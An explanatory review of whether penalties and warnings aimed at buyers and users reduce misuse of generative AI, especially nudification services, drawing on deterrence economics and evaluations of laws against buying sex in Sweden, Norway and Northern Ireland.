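# Do Demand-Side Controls Reduce the Misuse of Generative AI? Evidence from Laws and Campaigns Aimed at Buyers and Users

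## What demand-side controls are and what AI misuse services sell

A demand-side control is a law, penalty, warning or restriction that targets the person who buys, requests, views or possesses something harmful. A supply-side control targets the maker, seller, host or distributor. Sweden adopted the best-known demand-side control in 1999, when it made paying for sex a crime and left selling it legal. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a recent supply-side control, the European Union's ban on AI systems that make nude images of real people or edit the clothes out of their photos. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

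Governments have tried demand-side controls on prostitution, illegal drugs and images of child sexual abuse. Some supporters argue that buyers do wrong and deserve punishment whatever happens to the market. Others expect deterrence, meaning that people choose not to act because they expect a penalty or some other bad consequence. Data can test only the deterrence argument. Whether deterrence works now matters for generative AI because businesses sell fake nude images of real people, among other harmful things, to anyone who asks.

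With AI, the line between buyer and maker is blurred. Someone who uploads a photo and gets back a fake nude is a customer, but many legal systems also treat that person as the image's creator. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian found that only five of 63 American state laws on AI-made intimate images explicitly target the companies or people behind the technology. Nearly all the rest target individuals who create, solicit or share the images. That group includes distributors as well as customers, so the count doesn't show that American law already concentrates on demand. The EU ban also covers both supply and use. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), the agreed text covers selling such a system, selling one without reasonable safeguards, and "deployers" who use one to make the images.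 The AI Act of 2024 excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so this last part reaches businesses more clearly than private customers. It makes sense to classify these laws by who bears the penalty, so an offence of creating an image counts as a demand-side control when it punishes the person who wanted the image.

Demand-side controls come in a few forms, and they differ a lot in cost and reach:

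- An offence of buying, requesting, viewing or possessing. The choice of verb matters. A ban on buying misses anyone who gets the thing free, while a ban on possession covers that person too, but police usually have to search a device to prove it.
- A police warning, such as a letter, a visit or a text message to someone whom police suspect of being a customer, without a prosecution.
- A message on screen. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to show warnings to people who search for tools that make fake intimate images. They complained that the search engines showed no warnings and offered direct links instead.
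- An account ban or an identity check. Here a company usually does the work, and the user loses access or anonymity but faces no fine.

### What the services sell

An AI misuse service is a website, app, bot or seller that uses generative AI to produce harmful output for customers. The best-studied kind is the nudification tool, which turns a photo of a clothed person into one in which that person appears naked. A model keeps the real face and replaces the clothes with a plausible guess at the body underneath.

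Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*, examined 20 nudification sites in July 2024. They recorded what the sites advertised but uploaded no photos, so they did not test what the sites produce. Nineteen of the 20 specialised in undressing women, and nine also offered to put the person in the photo into a sexual scene. Half the sites mentioned that the user needs that person's consent, but none verified it. Checks had not improved much by the day the EU ban began. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, written with Benjamin Shultz, tested ten sites with an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the picture for its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The sites mostly rely on a tick-box in which the user claims to have consent. Because the person was fictional, the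 test doesn't settle what the sites would do with a real person's photo, though a tick-box gives them no way to tell the two apart.

Customers pay by monthly subscription or buy credits to spend on images. Free versions exist, but in 2024 they returned blurred or heavily watermarked images to push people into paying. Seventeen of the 20 sites took cryptocurrency, and five took nothing else. The average price at the cheapest paid tier was $0.31 an image. *The Tools and Tolls of AI Nudification* (Gibson, Butler and colleagues, 2025), a later article for a general audience, put the average at $0.64, but either price is low enough that money is hardly an obstacle.

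Some customers also promote or sell these services. Eight of the 20 sites paid selected users a share of the revenue from customers they brought in. The share was between 25 and 50 percent at the sites that disclosed it. Five sites sold access that let a buyer set up a competing site on the same model. A penalty for using these services would therefore apply to some people who also promote them.

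On request forums, buyers pay another person to make the content. The largest was MrDeepFakes, which closed in May 2025. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, collected 830 threads in which buyers offered to pay for a sexual video of a named person. Most buyers didn't state a price in public. In the 58 posts with a price that a buyer or seller would accept, prices ranged from $1 to $1,500 and averaged $87.50. That average is more than a hundred times what a nudification site charges for one image, though the forum price was for a video. Forum buyers also had to persuade a stranger to take the job, and they often left a written request behind.

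Civitai, a large and mainstream site for sharing AI image models, ran a milder version of the same thing. Its users could post "bounties", which are requests that offer a reward in a virtual currency bought with real money. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, gathered 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for depictions of real people, disproportionately famous women. Not all of the 323 were sexual. Civitai had rated the example images as adult in only 24 of them, although a request can also ask for sexual material in words. Many bounties asked for a small add-on file that steers a model towards a particular subject, not for a finished picture. The recipient can use such a file to make any number of pictures, so the number of requests may be far below the number of images that result.

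The third way to get these images requires no service once the user has the files. Some companies publish their image models for anyone to download, and people can run them on a home computer, where the developer can't see what they do and they can turn off any filter. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants built to depict identifiable individuals, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Downloads don't show how many images people made, since one person might make thousands with a file and another might never open it. Some paid sites also use openly available models. Mantzarlis found at least two that send customers' photos to what they label as Qwen, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

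For controls on users, these routes differ mainly in who else knows about the request. The operator of a paid site may hold the photo, an account and a payment record, although four of the 20 sites in the 2024 study required no login. On a forum, other members can read the request. When someone uses a home computer, there may be no one else who could report it to the police, and no evidence except on the device.

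Sellers also market chatbots for writing scam messages and malicious code, and their customers are a different crowd with a different motive, namely money.

### Displacement

Displacement occurs when users respond to a control by switching to another place, supplier, method or offence. Criminologists developed the idea for street crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists changes of time, place, target, tactic and offence. It does not include changes of supplier, presumably because a burglar, unlike a buyer, has no supplier.

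A change of place can mean that a man who used to buy sex in a city drives to the next town after the city bans it. Ding and colleagues describe a similar move online, when many members of a face-swapping community went to MrDeepFakes after Reddit banned their forum in 2018. A change of supplier means getting the same thing from someone else. When Civitai banned models of real people in April 2025, users re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another site that hosts AI models. A change of method means pursuing the same aim with a different technique. In an example from the European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022), a pickpocket who can no longer work unnoticed starts staging distractions. An AI user might stop using a paid site and run a model at home. A change of offence means switching to another crime, as when EUCPN's pickpocket faces more patrols and turns to shoplifting.

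The online cases here all followed supply-side controls. When a forum closes, its users can move to another. An offence of requesting fake nudes applies whichever site the user chooses, so changing supplier wouldn't make the request lawful. It might still lower the user's risk of being caught, if the new supplier keeps fewer records or the user no longer needs a supplier. This is a reason to expect demand-side controls to displace more users towards private methods than supply-side controls do, but that is a prediction and not a finding.

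Displacement doesn't always happen, and it isn't always harmful when it does. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing calls it benign when the new crime does less harm than the old one and malign when the move makes matters worse. If a control drives someone from a forum, where they would have bought one video, to a cheap site where they make 200 images of classmates, activity on the forum falls but the total harm grows. Crime can also fall in places that a control did not target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center, covered projects that try to prevent crime by changing the situations in which it occurs. Evaluators who looked for displacement observed it 26 percent of the time, and those who looked for diffusion observed it 27 percent of the time. Most of these projects did not involve online markets, though, and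 moving to another website takes far less effort than moving to another town.

### Why a quieter market may not mean less harm

The net effect of a control matters for policy, and it equals the harm the control prevents minus the harm it moves or adds. A fall in one visible market measures only part of this effect. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 requests a month for fake nudes, and the count drops to 600 after a new law. If 250 of the missing requests moved to a private chat group and 100 people began making the images at home, the law prevented only 50 requests. Police who counted only the forum would credit the law with preventing 400, eight times too many. EUCPN makes the same point about ordinary policing, where crime can move outside the district of the force that is counting it.

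Researchers therefore use several outcomes, none of them ideal. Purchases come closest to what a demand-side control is supposed to change, but buyers of illegal things hide them, and paying in cryptocurrency makes them harder to trace. Searches are easier to collect. Han and colleagues, for example, found that Google searches for deepfakes rose from 2021, along with paid requests and uploads on MrDeepFakes. But people can also search out of curiosity or because they saw a news story about the law being studied.

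Arrests are a less reliable measure than they seem because they depend on police effort. Arrests of buyers will rise after a new offence is created even if buying falls. Prices are more useful because sellers tend to cut them when customers stay away, whereas a shortage of sellers pushes them up. At a few dozen cents an image, though, prices may not have much room to move in either direction.

Deaths matter mainly in research on drug laws, where they measure a serious harm directly and are hard to hide. For fake intimate images the nearest thing is the number of victims who come forward. That number has a particular weakness here, since a person can only report an image that they know about. A control that pushed users from sharing images to keeping them at home could cut reports sharply while the number of images stayed the same. (Whether an image that nobody else ever sees does as much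 harm as a shared one is a fair question, and the answer affects how much such a shift is worth.)

### Two ways to estimate what would have happened anyway

Even a good outcome measure needs a comparison, because outcomes can change for reasons unrelated to the demand-side control. Researchers can rarely assign a new law at random, so they look for a natural experiment, where a change in law or circumstances happens to affect one group and not another.

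Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a country bans buying something and purchases fall from 100 a month to 70, while in a neighbouring country without a ban they fall from 100 to 85. The estimated effect is (70 − 100) − (85 − 100) = −15, so half of the fall would have happened anyway. This assumes that purchases in the two countries would have moved in parallel without the ban. Researchers check this, imperfectly, by seeing whether they did so beforehand. The estimate is also misleading if the ban causes displacement, meaning that buyers go elsewhere instead of stopping. If the ban prevents no purchases but moves ten a month across the border, purchases go to 90 at home and 110 next door. The formula then gives (90 − 100) − (110 − 100) = −20, even though the total hasn't changed.

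Researchers use synthetic control when no single unaffected unit is a good match for the affected one. They build a weighted mix of unaffected units that closely tracks the affected unit's past, and use it to estimate what would have happened without the change. The effect at time $t$ is $Y_t - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$, where $Y_t$ is the outcome in the affected unit, $Y_{jt}$ is the outcome in comparison unit $j$, and the weights $w_j$ come from the period before the change. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used this method to study three other websites after the US House passed a law against publishing such images and MrDeepFakes closed about a week later. For each site, the study used the other pornographic categories to estimate how many weekly posts the fake-image sections would otherwise have had, then compared the actual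 number with that estimate. This method assumes that the other categories were unaffected. However, British regulators were starting to enforce new rules on illegal content at about the same time, and the rules applied to each website as a whole. If they put people off posting ordinary pornography more than fakes, the estimate would be too low and the fake-image sections would seem to have grown more than they did.

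## Economic models of punishing buyers

Economists treat a penalty for buyers as an extra cost of buying. If the penalty deters buyers, purchases should fall after a government introduces it, and prices and sellers' incomes may change as well. These predictions make the deterrence argument specific enough to test against data.

That extra cost is the expected penalty, which is the chance that police catch the buyer multiplied by what the punishment costs the buyer. If police catch one buyer for every 1,000 purchases and the fine is $2,000, the expected penalty is $2 per purchase. That hardly matters to someone who pays $200 for sex, but it is more than six times the 31 cents that a nudification site might charge for an image. The chance of being caught is hard to measure, though the next section reports an estimate for people who buy sex.

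The economist Gary Becker gave this idea its standard form in 1968. Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*, set it out as a comparison. A person breaks the law when

$(1-p)\,U_{\text{crime}} + p\,U_{\text{punished}} > U_{\text{legal}}$

Here $p$ is the probability of being caught, $U_{\text{crime}}$ is the person's gain from the crime if they aren't caught, $U_{\text{punished}}$ is the (negative) value of being punished, and $U_{\text{legal}}$ is their gain from obeying the law. Raising $p$ or making the punishment worse lowers the left-hand side, so fewer people should offend.

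Most of the evidence is against the idea that a government can save money on policing and make up for it with heavier fines. This would work if people cared only about the average outcome, because they would then find a one-in-1,000 chance of a $2,000 fine as bad as a one-in-100 chance of a $200 fine.

### Catching more people or punishing them harder

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed deterrence research in 2013. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of that review, says the certainty of being caught is "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin makes a narrower claim in *Deterrence*, a later chapter on the same evidence. The certainty of punishment depends on the probability of arrest, then of prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and nearly all the evidence that certainty deters concerns arrest.

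The studies of severity that Nagin trusts most give mixed results, and the effects are mostly small. In Florida, offending barely drops at 18, when courts start treating offenders as adults and punishments jump. A US survey found that young men put their risk of jail for stealing a car about five percentage points higher once they reached adult age, but did not clearly report committing less crime. California's "three strikes" law, which threatened people with 25 years or more for a third serious conviction, lowered arrest rates among people with two strikes to about 20 percent below those of similar people with one, although the prison costs probably far exceeded the benefit. Extra policing has a better record. In one randomised experiment, roughly doubling patrols at high-crime spots cut calls to police about crime by 6 to 13 percent.

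Nagin's explanation is that an arrest can harm people even if the court then imposes a light sentence, because family and friends may disapprove and they may lose a job or their standing in the community. This seems especially likely to apply to buyers. Someone who has paid for sex or for fake nudes of a colleague may fear a police letter arriving at home more than the fine.

This research is an imperfect guide to buyers, however, because most of the severity studies looked at additions to sentences that were already heavy. Nagin believes that the first increments of punishment deter much more than later ones, and a new offence of buying starts from no punishment at all. In a randomised trial with people who owed court fines, the imminent threat of even a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay. So the finding that severity matters little may not apply to the step from no penalty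 to a modest one.

The policing evidence has a different problem, because police deter mainly by being visible. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud rose less. A purchase made on a phone at home is more like fraud than robbery, since no visible police presence deterred it in the first place.

Abramovaite and her co-workers tested the effects of certainty, severity and speed together, using records from 41 police areas in England and Wales between 1994 and 2008. Theft and burglary fell where police solved a larger share of crimes. Longer sentences were associated with less burglary but not less theft, and faster court proceedings affected only theft. Nothing they measured had a significant effect on violence. Buying is a planned act like theft, so these results are mildly encouraging for demand-side controls. But for most buying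 offences, nobody can calculate a detection rate, because buyers don't report their purchases the way victims report thefts, so the total number of offences is unknown.

Mears and Stafford (2025) object in *Getting Deterrence Right* that most studies examine only the certainty, severity or speed of punishment, although every punishment has all three. This can mislead, because a heavier sentence may have almost no effect when the chance of arrest is tiny and a considerable effect when it is high. They also point out that people learn from getting away with offenses and from watching others do so. If police rarely enforced a ban on buying, buyers would often learn this way, and the ban's effect could fade after the first year or two.

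This research implies that bans on buying should reduce purchases more where police catch or warn more buyers, and that raising the maximum sentence alone should have little effect. If a ban reduced purchases just as much in places without enforcement, that would be evidence against the expected-penalty account, or at least evidence that something else also reduced purchases.

### What happens to prices and spending

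So far the model covers one person's decision. To predict what a penalty does to a whole market, economists need sellers as well. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, built a model for illegal drugs that has room for penalties on either side. Many sellers compete, and each extra unit costs the same to supply, including the cost of seized goods and the risk of prison. Competition pushes the price down to that unit cost. The full price to the buyer is

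$P_e = c(E) + T$

where $c$ is the unit cost, $E$ is the effort that governments put into catching sellers, and $T$ is the cost they impose on each purchase by a user. $T$ includes inconvenience as well as punishment, so an identity check belongs in it just as a fine does.

The result depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1 percent. Demand is inelastic when the quantity changes by less than 1 percent. Becker and colleagues warn that no estimate for illegal drugs is reliable, but the estimates cluster around −0.5. At −0.5, a 10 percent rise in the full price cuts purchases by 5 percent. The table starts from 1,000 purchases at $100 each and raises the full price by $10, first through sellers' costs and then through a penalty on buyers.

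| | Money price | Expected penalty on buyer | Purchases | Money paid to sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | $100 | $0 | 1,000 | $100,000 |
| Enforcement against sellers | $110 | $0 | 950 | $104,500 |
| Penalty on buyers | $100 | $10 | 950 | $95,000 |

Enforcement against sellers reduces purchases but raises spending by 4.5 percent, because few customers stop buying and the rest pay more. (For small changes, spending rises by $1 + \varepsilon$ times the percentage rise in cost, where $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity. This gives 5 percent here, slightly above the exact figure.) In this model, the extra money only covers the sellers' extra costs on average. But sellers who avoid arrest make large profits, and Becker and colleagues argue that these profits pay for corruption and violence.

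A penalty on buyers produces the same fall in purchases while cutting sellers' income by 5 percent. This is the main economic argument for demand-side controls, and it is a good one where the sellers are dangerous. But the remaining buyers bear 950 × $10 = $9,500 in fear, inconvenience and punishment, which equals the gap between the two spending figures. Some of that cost becomes state revenue if the penalty is a fine, but not if it is prison.

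In the version above, the penalty doesn't change the price because competition ties the price to a constant unit cost. Supporters of such penalties often expect the price to fall too, and it does if supply slopes upwards, meaning that each additional unit costs more to provide than the one before. Sellers then stop providing the units that cost them most when customers leave. If a 1 percent fall in price makes sellers offer 1 percent less, the same $10 penalty cuts purchases and the money price by about 3.3 percent each, which lowers the price to roughly $96.70. Buyers now face a full price of about $106.70, so sellers in effect absorb a third of the penalty.

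The money price does not rise in either case. A clear rise in price after a ban on buying would therefore count against the model, unless the police had also started to pursue sellers or customers were paying extra for discretion. An unchanged price is weak evidence for or against the model. If each additional AI image takes about as much computing power as the last, the supply curve is close to flat, and demand could fall a lot without changing the price.

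Real markets have not always behaved as this kind of model predicts when sellers are punished. Caulkins and Reuter (2010), in *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices*, judge it plausible that a cocaine seller in the United States was more than five times as likely to go to prison in 2005 as in 1985. Over those years, the price of cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, fell to about a quarter of its 1985 level. They still think enforcement raises prices in the long run, other things being equal, but that drug markets can spend long periods out of equilibrium. They also suggest that enforcement is better at preventing a mass market from forming than at shrinking an existing one.

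Cocaine consumption probably fell along with the price from the late 1980s, as they would if demand were shrinking. This is not evidence that penalties on users worked, because most of the growth in imprisonment came from selling offences, and even people in prison for possession had mostly taken part in distribution. I think the lesson for buyer penalties is that prices can move for twenty years for reasons outside the model.

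### Which side of the sex market to punish

In the table, purchases fall by the same amount whichever side bears the cost. Samuel Lee and Petra Persson, in *Human Trafficking and Regulating Prostitution* (2022), study a market where it matters more which side bears the cost. In their model, some people sell sex by choice, and traffickers coerce others into it. People who sell by choice leave when the work pays too little compared with their alternatives. Traffickers also respond to the price, but their victims cannot leave. Customers don't divide neatly between the two groups, so both sell in one market.

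A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. At a price of $P$, customers want $120 - P$ purchases a week, voluntary sellers offer $P - 20$ and traffickers offer $0.5P$. Supply equals demand at a price of 56, with 36 voluntary and 28 coerced sales. The next table shows the effect of a penalty of 20 per sale, depending on who bears it.

| Who bears the penalty | Price | Voluntary sales | Coerced sales |
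|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 | 36 | 28 |
| Voluntary sellers only | 64 | 24 | 32 |
| Buyers | 48 | 28 | 24 |
| Voluntary sellers and traffickers equally | 68 | 28 | 24 |

When the penalty falls only on voluntary sellers, some of them leave, the price rises and traffickers sell more. A law against selling sex could have this effect if police arrest sellers but rarely the traffickers behind them. A penalty on buyers lowers the price and reduces both voluntary and trafficked sales. In this model, it does better than a penalty on voluntary sellers alone because it reaches every transaction. A seller penalty that traffickers could not dodge would do equally well, which is why the last two rows have identical sales.

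Punishing buyers harms voluntary sellers, who earn less and lose some of their customers. Lee and Persson therefore favour a mixed policy of licensing voluntary sellers and punishing customers who buy outside the licensed market. Their argument depends on a licence that traffickers can't fake or obtain for their victims, which would be hard for a licensing office to ensure.

The prediction for buyers would be contradicted if prices rose after a country banned buying, or if coerced sales held steady while voluntary ones fell. The second is hard to check because estimates of trafficking mostly reflect what police look for. The model also leaves out how dangerous each sale is. If a ban scares off cautious customers first, sales could fall while each remaining sale becomes riskier.

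### Penalties that change norms

Some people may stop buying because a law persuades them that buying is wrong, even if they don't expect the police to catch them. This differs from the informal costs that Nagin describes, which arise only if other people find out about the purchase. In the market model, a penalty raises the full price to buyers, while a change in norms reduces how much they want to buy at any price.

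Becker and colleagues treat public persuasion, such as the "just say no" campaign against drugs, in much the same way. Enforcement against sellers is a poor tool when demand is inelastic, but the effect of persuasion does not depend on elasticity. People who are only mildly interested are also easier to persuade. An on-screen warning might persuade users even when they know they won't be prosecuted. The model does not show whether a criminal penalty persuades people better than a cheap advertising campaign, and the question remains open.

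The norm argument has testable consequences, although its supporters can explain away any result by saying that attitudes take a generation to change. If the law changes norms, purchases should fall even among people it can't reach, such as residents who travel to a country where buying is legal. The fall should also last through a period when police stop enforcing the law. Surveys of attitudes are weaker evidence because people may learn what answer to give without changing what they do. Attitudes may also have been changing before the law passed, in which case the law is as much a result of the new norm as a cause of it.

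### Adding up the net effect

None of these models includes what people buy instead. To include it, take $N$ users of some service before a control. A share $s$ of them stop, a share $m$ move to a substitute, and the rest carry on as before. Each user causes harm $h_0$ in the original market and $h_1$ in the substitute. The change in total harm is

$\Delta H = N\,[\,m(h_1 - h_0) - s\,h_0\,]$

A negative result means the control reduced harm. The first term is the harm that people add by moving to a substitute (or remove, if the substitute is milder), and the second is the harm that ends when people stop.

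Suppose that, of 1,000 users who each cause 1 unit of harm, 20 percent stop and 30 percent move to a substitute. If the substitute is one and a half times as harmful, the movers add 300 × 0.5 = 150 units and the stoppers remove 200, so harm falls by 50. If it is twice as harmful, the movers add 300 and harm rises by 100. A count of the original service's users would fall by 500 in both cases.

The control reduces harm as long as $h_1/h_0$, the harm of the substitute relative to the original, is less than $1 + s/m$, where $s$ is the share of users who stop and $m$ is the share who move to the substitute. If two users stop for every three who move, the limit is about 1.67. Researchers therefore only need to judge whether the substitute's relative harm is above or below that limit. If nobody moves, the control reduces harm as long as anyone stops, and if nobody stops, it reduces harm only when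 the substitute is less harmful than the original.

The formula assumes that the people who stop were causing as much harm as everyone else, which is doubtful. Those with the weakest interest are the easiest to deter, and they were probably buying least. Suppose the 200 stoppers each caused half as much harm as each mover, and the substitute is still one and a half times as harmful as the original. The stoppers then remove 100 units of harm while the movers add 150, so harm rises by 50 instead of falling by 50, as in the simple version. The formula also leaves out the harm that enforcement does, for instance to sellers or users' families, and any new users attracted by publicity about the law.

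To refute a claim that a demand-side control reduced harm, a study therefore has to look at what users might have done instead. Buyers of sex might have gone to neighbouring countries, drug users might have switched to other drugs, and users of AI services might have run models at home.

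## Sex purchase laws in government evaluations and crime statistics

In the economic model, a penalty on buyers cuts purchases without raising prices, and cuts them more where police catch more buyers. Laws against buying sex are a good test of this because several governments have adopted much the same law and then paid researchers to evaluate it. Sweden's law dates from 1999, Norway's from 2009, Northern Ireland's from 2015, France's from 2016 and the Republic of Ireland's from 2017. *The Effect of the Sex Buyer Law on the Market for Sex* (Backus and Nguyen 2021) also lists Iceland, Canada and Israel.

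All these laws punish the buyer but not the seller. The same countries usually punish pimping and brothel-keeping too, so researchers can rarely observe a demand-side control by itself.

### How often police catch buyers

Police catch very few. The table gives the enforcement figures for three of the laws.

| Place | Period | Action against buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1999 | 94 police reports, 10 fines |
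| Northern Ireland | June 2015 to December 2018 | 15 arrests, 2 convictions |
| Republic of Ireland | 2017 to mid-2024 | 280 recorded incidents, 161 prosecutions directed, 15 convictions |

The Swedish figures come from Adema, Folke and Rickne's *Does banning the purchase of sex increase cases of rape*, which puts the expected cost to a Swedish buyer at a tenth of a US cent. The Northern Irish figures come from the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Report published on impact of sex purchase offence* (2019), and the Irish figures from the Irish Department of Justice's *Review of the Operation of Section 7A*.

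Police in Northern Ireland estimated that 800 men a day pay for sex, according to Backus and Nguyen. That implies roughly a million purchases over the period in the table, with about one arrest for every 70,000. If every arrest had ended in a £1,000 fine, the expected penalty would have been about 1.4 pence per purchase, while the average fee in the reviews that Backus and Nguyen collected across the UK was £213. Even a buyer who would pay £50,000 to avoid the shame of an arrest faces an expected cost of only about 70 pence per purchase.

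At these odds, the expected-penalty account predicts almost no effect. If purchases did fall noticeably, something else must have caused the drop, such as buyers overestimating the risk or coming to think that buying was wrong.

Irish police and prosecutors told their government's reviewers that cases are hard to bring because finding buyers takes a lot of staff time, police have limited power to arrest and question them, and a conviction in practice requires the buyer to admit guilt. The maximum fine for a first offence is €500, which gives police little reason to spend that time.

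### Fewer sellers on the street

A Swedish government inquiry reported in 2010 that street prostitution had roughly halved since the country banned buying sex. It compared Sweden with Denmark and Norway, where street prostitution had grown over the same years, and called the Swedish decline a direct result of the law. The government had asked for an evaluation that assumed buying sex would remain illegal, so the inquiry could not recommend repeal.

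Few dispute that street selling fell in Sweden, but the cause is contested. Backus and Nguyen point out that the share of Swedes with internet access rose from 41.4 percent in 1999 to 90.9 percent in 2010, and sellers who can find customers online have less reason to stand in the street. Comparing Sweden with Denmark and Norway partly addresses this problem, since the internet spread there as well. But if some foreign sellers chose Oslo or Copenhagen because Stockholm had become less profitable, the ban moved their street selling instead of preventing it, and the gap between the countries counts them twice, once as a decrease in Sweden and once as an increase in its neighbours.

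According to Adema and colleagues, the inquiry also concluded that the ban had slowed the growth of internet-based prostitution. That conclusion is harder to establish because nobody had a reliable count of indoor selling from before 1999. Regan (2025), a member of the Scottish Parliament who sponsored a bill to ban buying sex, argues that online advertising has grown everywhere, so its growth in Sweden is not evidence against the law. This is reasonable, but it means neither side can use online advertising in Sweden to show how the law affected the total market.

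Norway's evaluators tried to estimate the total. The consulting firm behind Vista Analyse's *Evaluering av forbudet mot kjøp av seksuelle tjenester* worked for the Ministry of Justice in the first half of 2014, five years after the ban. For the street it used counts by field workers in Oslo, which had settled at 40 to 65 percent of the level before the law. For the indoor market it had only advertisements and interviews, and its best estimate was a fall of 10 to 20 percent, "with a high degree of uncertainty". (The evaluators added that the indoor share of the market had therefore decreased. If the street shrank more, the indoor share must have increased.)

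The comparison behind Norway's result is weaker than the counts. Vista Analyse had no group unaffected by the law, so it used economic conditions to estimate what would have happened without it. The 2008 financial crisis had cut demand and raised unemployment elsewhere in Europe but had little effect on Norway, which made Norway attractive to sellers. Vista Analyse estimated that without the law, the 2014 market would have been about 15 percent larger than in 2008 and 45 percent larger than it actually was. These figures imply that the actual market was about a fifth smaller than in 2008.

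The argument is plausible, but it depends on 2008 being a fair starting point. The number of sellers had jumped that year, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. Two details support a real effect of the law. The market was smallest straight after the ban, and the number of sellers fell clearly whenever police targeted the market, which is what deterrence theory predicts. But police may also drive sellers away directly by enforcing the laws on pimping and trafficking.

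Sellers described a "buyer's market" with lower prices, as the model predicts when supply slopes upwards. But Vista Analyse thought increased competition across Europe explained the lower prices better than the law alone.

### Northern Ireland's advertisements

Northern Ireland required its government to review its ban on buying sex after three years, and the Department of Justice hired a team from Queen's University Belfast to do it. The team analysed 173,460 advertisements, mostly to compare the years before and after the ban, and surveyed sellers and buyers. The number of different people advertising online rose from 3,351 to 3,973, and sellers said demand had gone up. The estimated number of active street sellers fell from 20 in 2014 to fewer than ten. The team concluded that the law had minimal effect on demand. It couldn't judge the effect on trafficking because it found no fall in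 demand that could have caused one.

The main objection comes from Smith's *A Reanalysis of the Equality Model in Northern Ireland*, published by Nordic Model Now, a group that campaigns for buyer bans. News reports had said that advertisements rose by 5 percent after the ban, but Smith noticed that the period studied after the ban was also about 5 percent longer than the period before it (1,309 days compared with 1,246).

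The second period is 5.1 percent longer than the first, so a 5 percent increase in total advertisements is no increase per day. The daily rate hardly changed between the periods, averaging about 68 advertisements across both. Correcting for the unequal periods removes the evidence that the market grew but leaves the finding of minimal effect standing. The number of advertisers rose 19 percent, which the unequal periods can't fully explain. More people advertising while the daily number of advertisements stays flat could mean that sellers were staying for shorter visits.

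Smith goes further and argues that the trade shrank dramatically. In 2014 researchers counted an average of 772 advertisements a day across all sites, against 308 in the 2019 review, a fall of 60 percent. However, sites that carried 38 percent of the 2014 advertisements had since closed or stopped taking them, some for reasons unconnected with Northern Irish law. On the three sites that appear in both studies, Smith finds a fall of 46 percent, from 479 to 259. The later figure for one of these sites, Escort Ireland, is an average over 2012 to 2018, so nearly half of the days it covers came before the ban. The two studies also sampled days differently and used different rules for which old advertisements to count.

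Smith's best evidence is a 28.5 percent fall in the daily rate between 2014 and 2017. But 2014 may have been an unusually busy year, and a comparison that starts at a peak will usually show a fall. Backus and Nguyen report, from the Belfast team's own data, that seller profiles in Ireland increased from 2013 to 2014.

Smith writes for a campaign, and the academic who led the Belfast review submitted written opposition to the ban before it passed. Their partisanship doesn't make either set of numbers wrong, but it is a reason to prefer research that doesn't depend on either side's choice of years.

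### A comparison with the rest of the United Kingdom

Backus and Nguyen provide the strongest test of any of these laws. Northern Ireland banned buying sex while England, Scotland and Wales did not, although politicians in all four had debated a ban. They argue that this is a natural experiment because the ban could have passed elsewhere and the committee vote on it in Northern Ireland was narrow. The committee vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because the full Assembly then backed the ban by 81 votes to 10. Backus and Nguyen used customer reviews from two sites for finding sellers. The reviews gave the date, place and fee, so they are a proxy for purchases, unlike advertisements.

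They then built a synthetic control from a weighted mix of British regions, with Cheshire weighted most heavily (26 percent), followed by East Anglia and Kent. Reviewed purchases in Northern Ireland were about 53 percent below this control in the six months after the ban and about 39 percent below it in the next 18 months. After about two years the gap had mostly closed. Fees per minute also fell by around 6 percent, but had recovered by the first half of 2017.

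Purchases and prices fell together, as the model predicts for a penalty on buyers. But the drop in purchases is very large for an expected penalty of about a penny, so buyers probably overestimated the risk at first. Backus and Nguyen suggest that buyers later learned how hard the law was to enforce. After just over a year, police had investigated only ten men, and the first conviction came in June 2018. Mears and Stafford's argument about learning from unpunished offences would predict that deterrence fades in this way.

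Displacement across the border may also explain the recovery. Until the Republic of Ireland banned buying sex in March 2017, men from Northern Ireland could legally do so there. The ban removed the legal advantage of crossing the border. The timing fits, but no one has measured how many buyers crossed.

The fall in reviews may also exaggerate the fall in purchases, because buyers have a good reason not to describe an offence on a public website. Backus and Nguyen accept this but give four reasons to think purchases fell too: customers and sellers both need reviews to build a reputation, nearly two-fifths of the buyers in the Belfast team's survey said the law would make them buy less or stop, prices fell, and police recorded fewer offences of controlling prostitution than the comparison with Britain would predict. The price evidence is the most persuasive, since fear of leaving a review would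 not lower prices.

Nearly all the Northern Irish reviews in their data came from one site and all the British ones from another. The second site hid old reviews when both accounts had closed, which made British purchases appear to grow faster than they did. The researchers removed each region's earlier trend before comparing the regions, which helps only if those trends would have continued.

Purchases can fall while advertisements stay flat, because sellers may keep advertising, or even advertise more, when they have fewer customers. Vista Analyse took more advertising and lower prices in Norway as signs that demand had fallen, whereas the Belfast team took a larger number of advertisers in Northern Ireland as a sign that demand had not fallen. Without data on prices or purchases, the same trend in advertising can support either conclusion.

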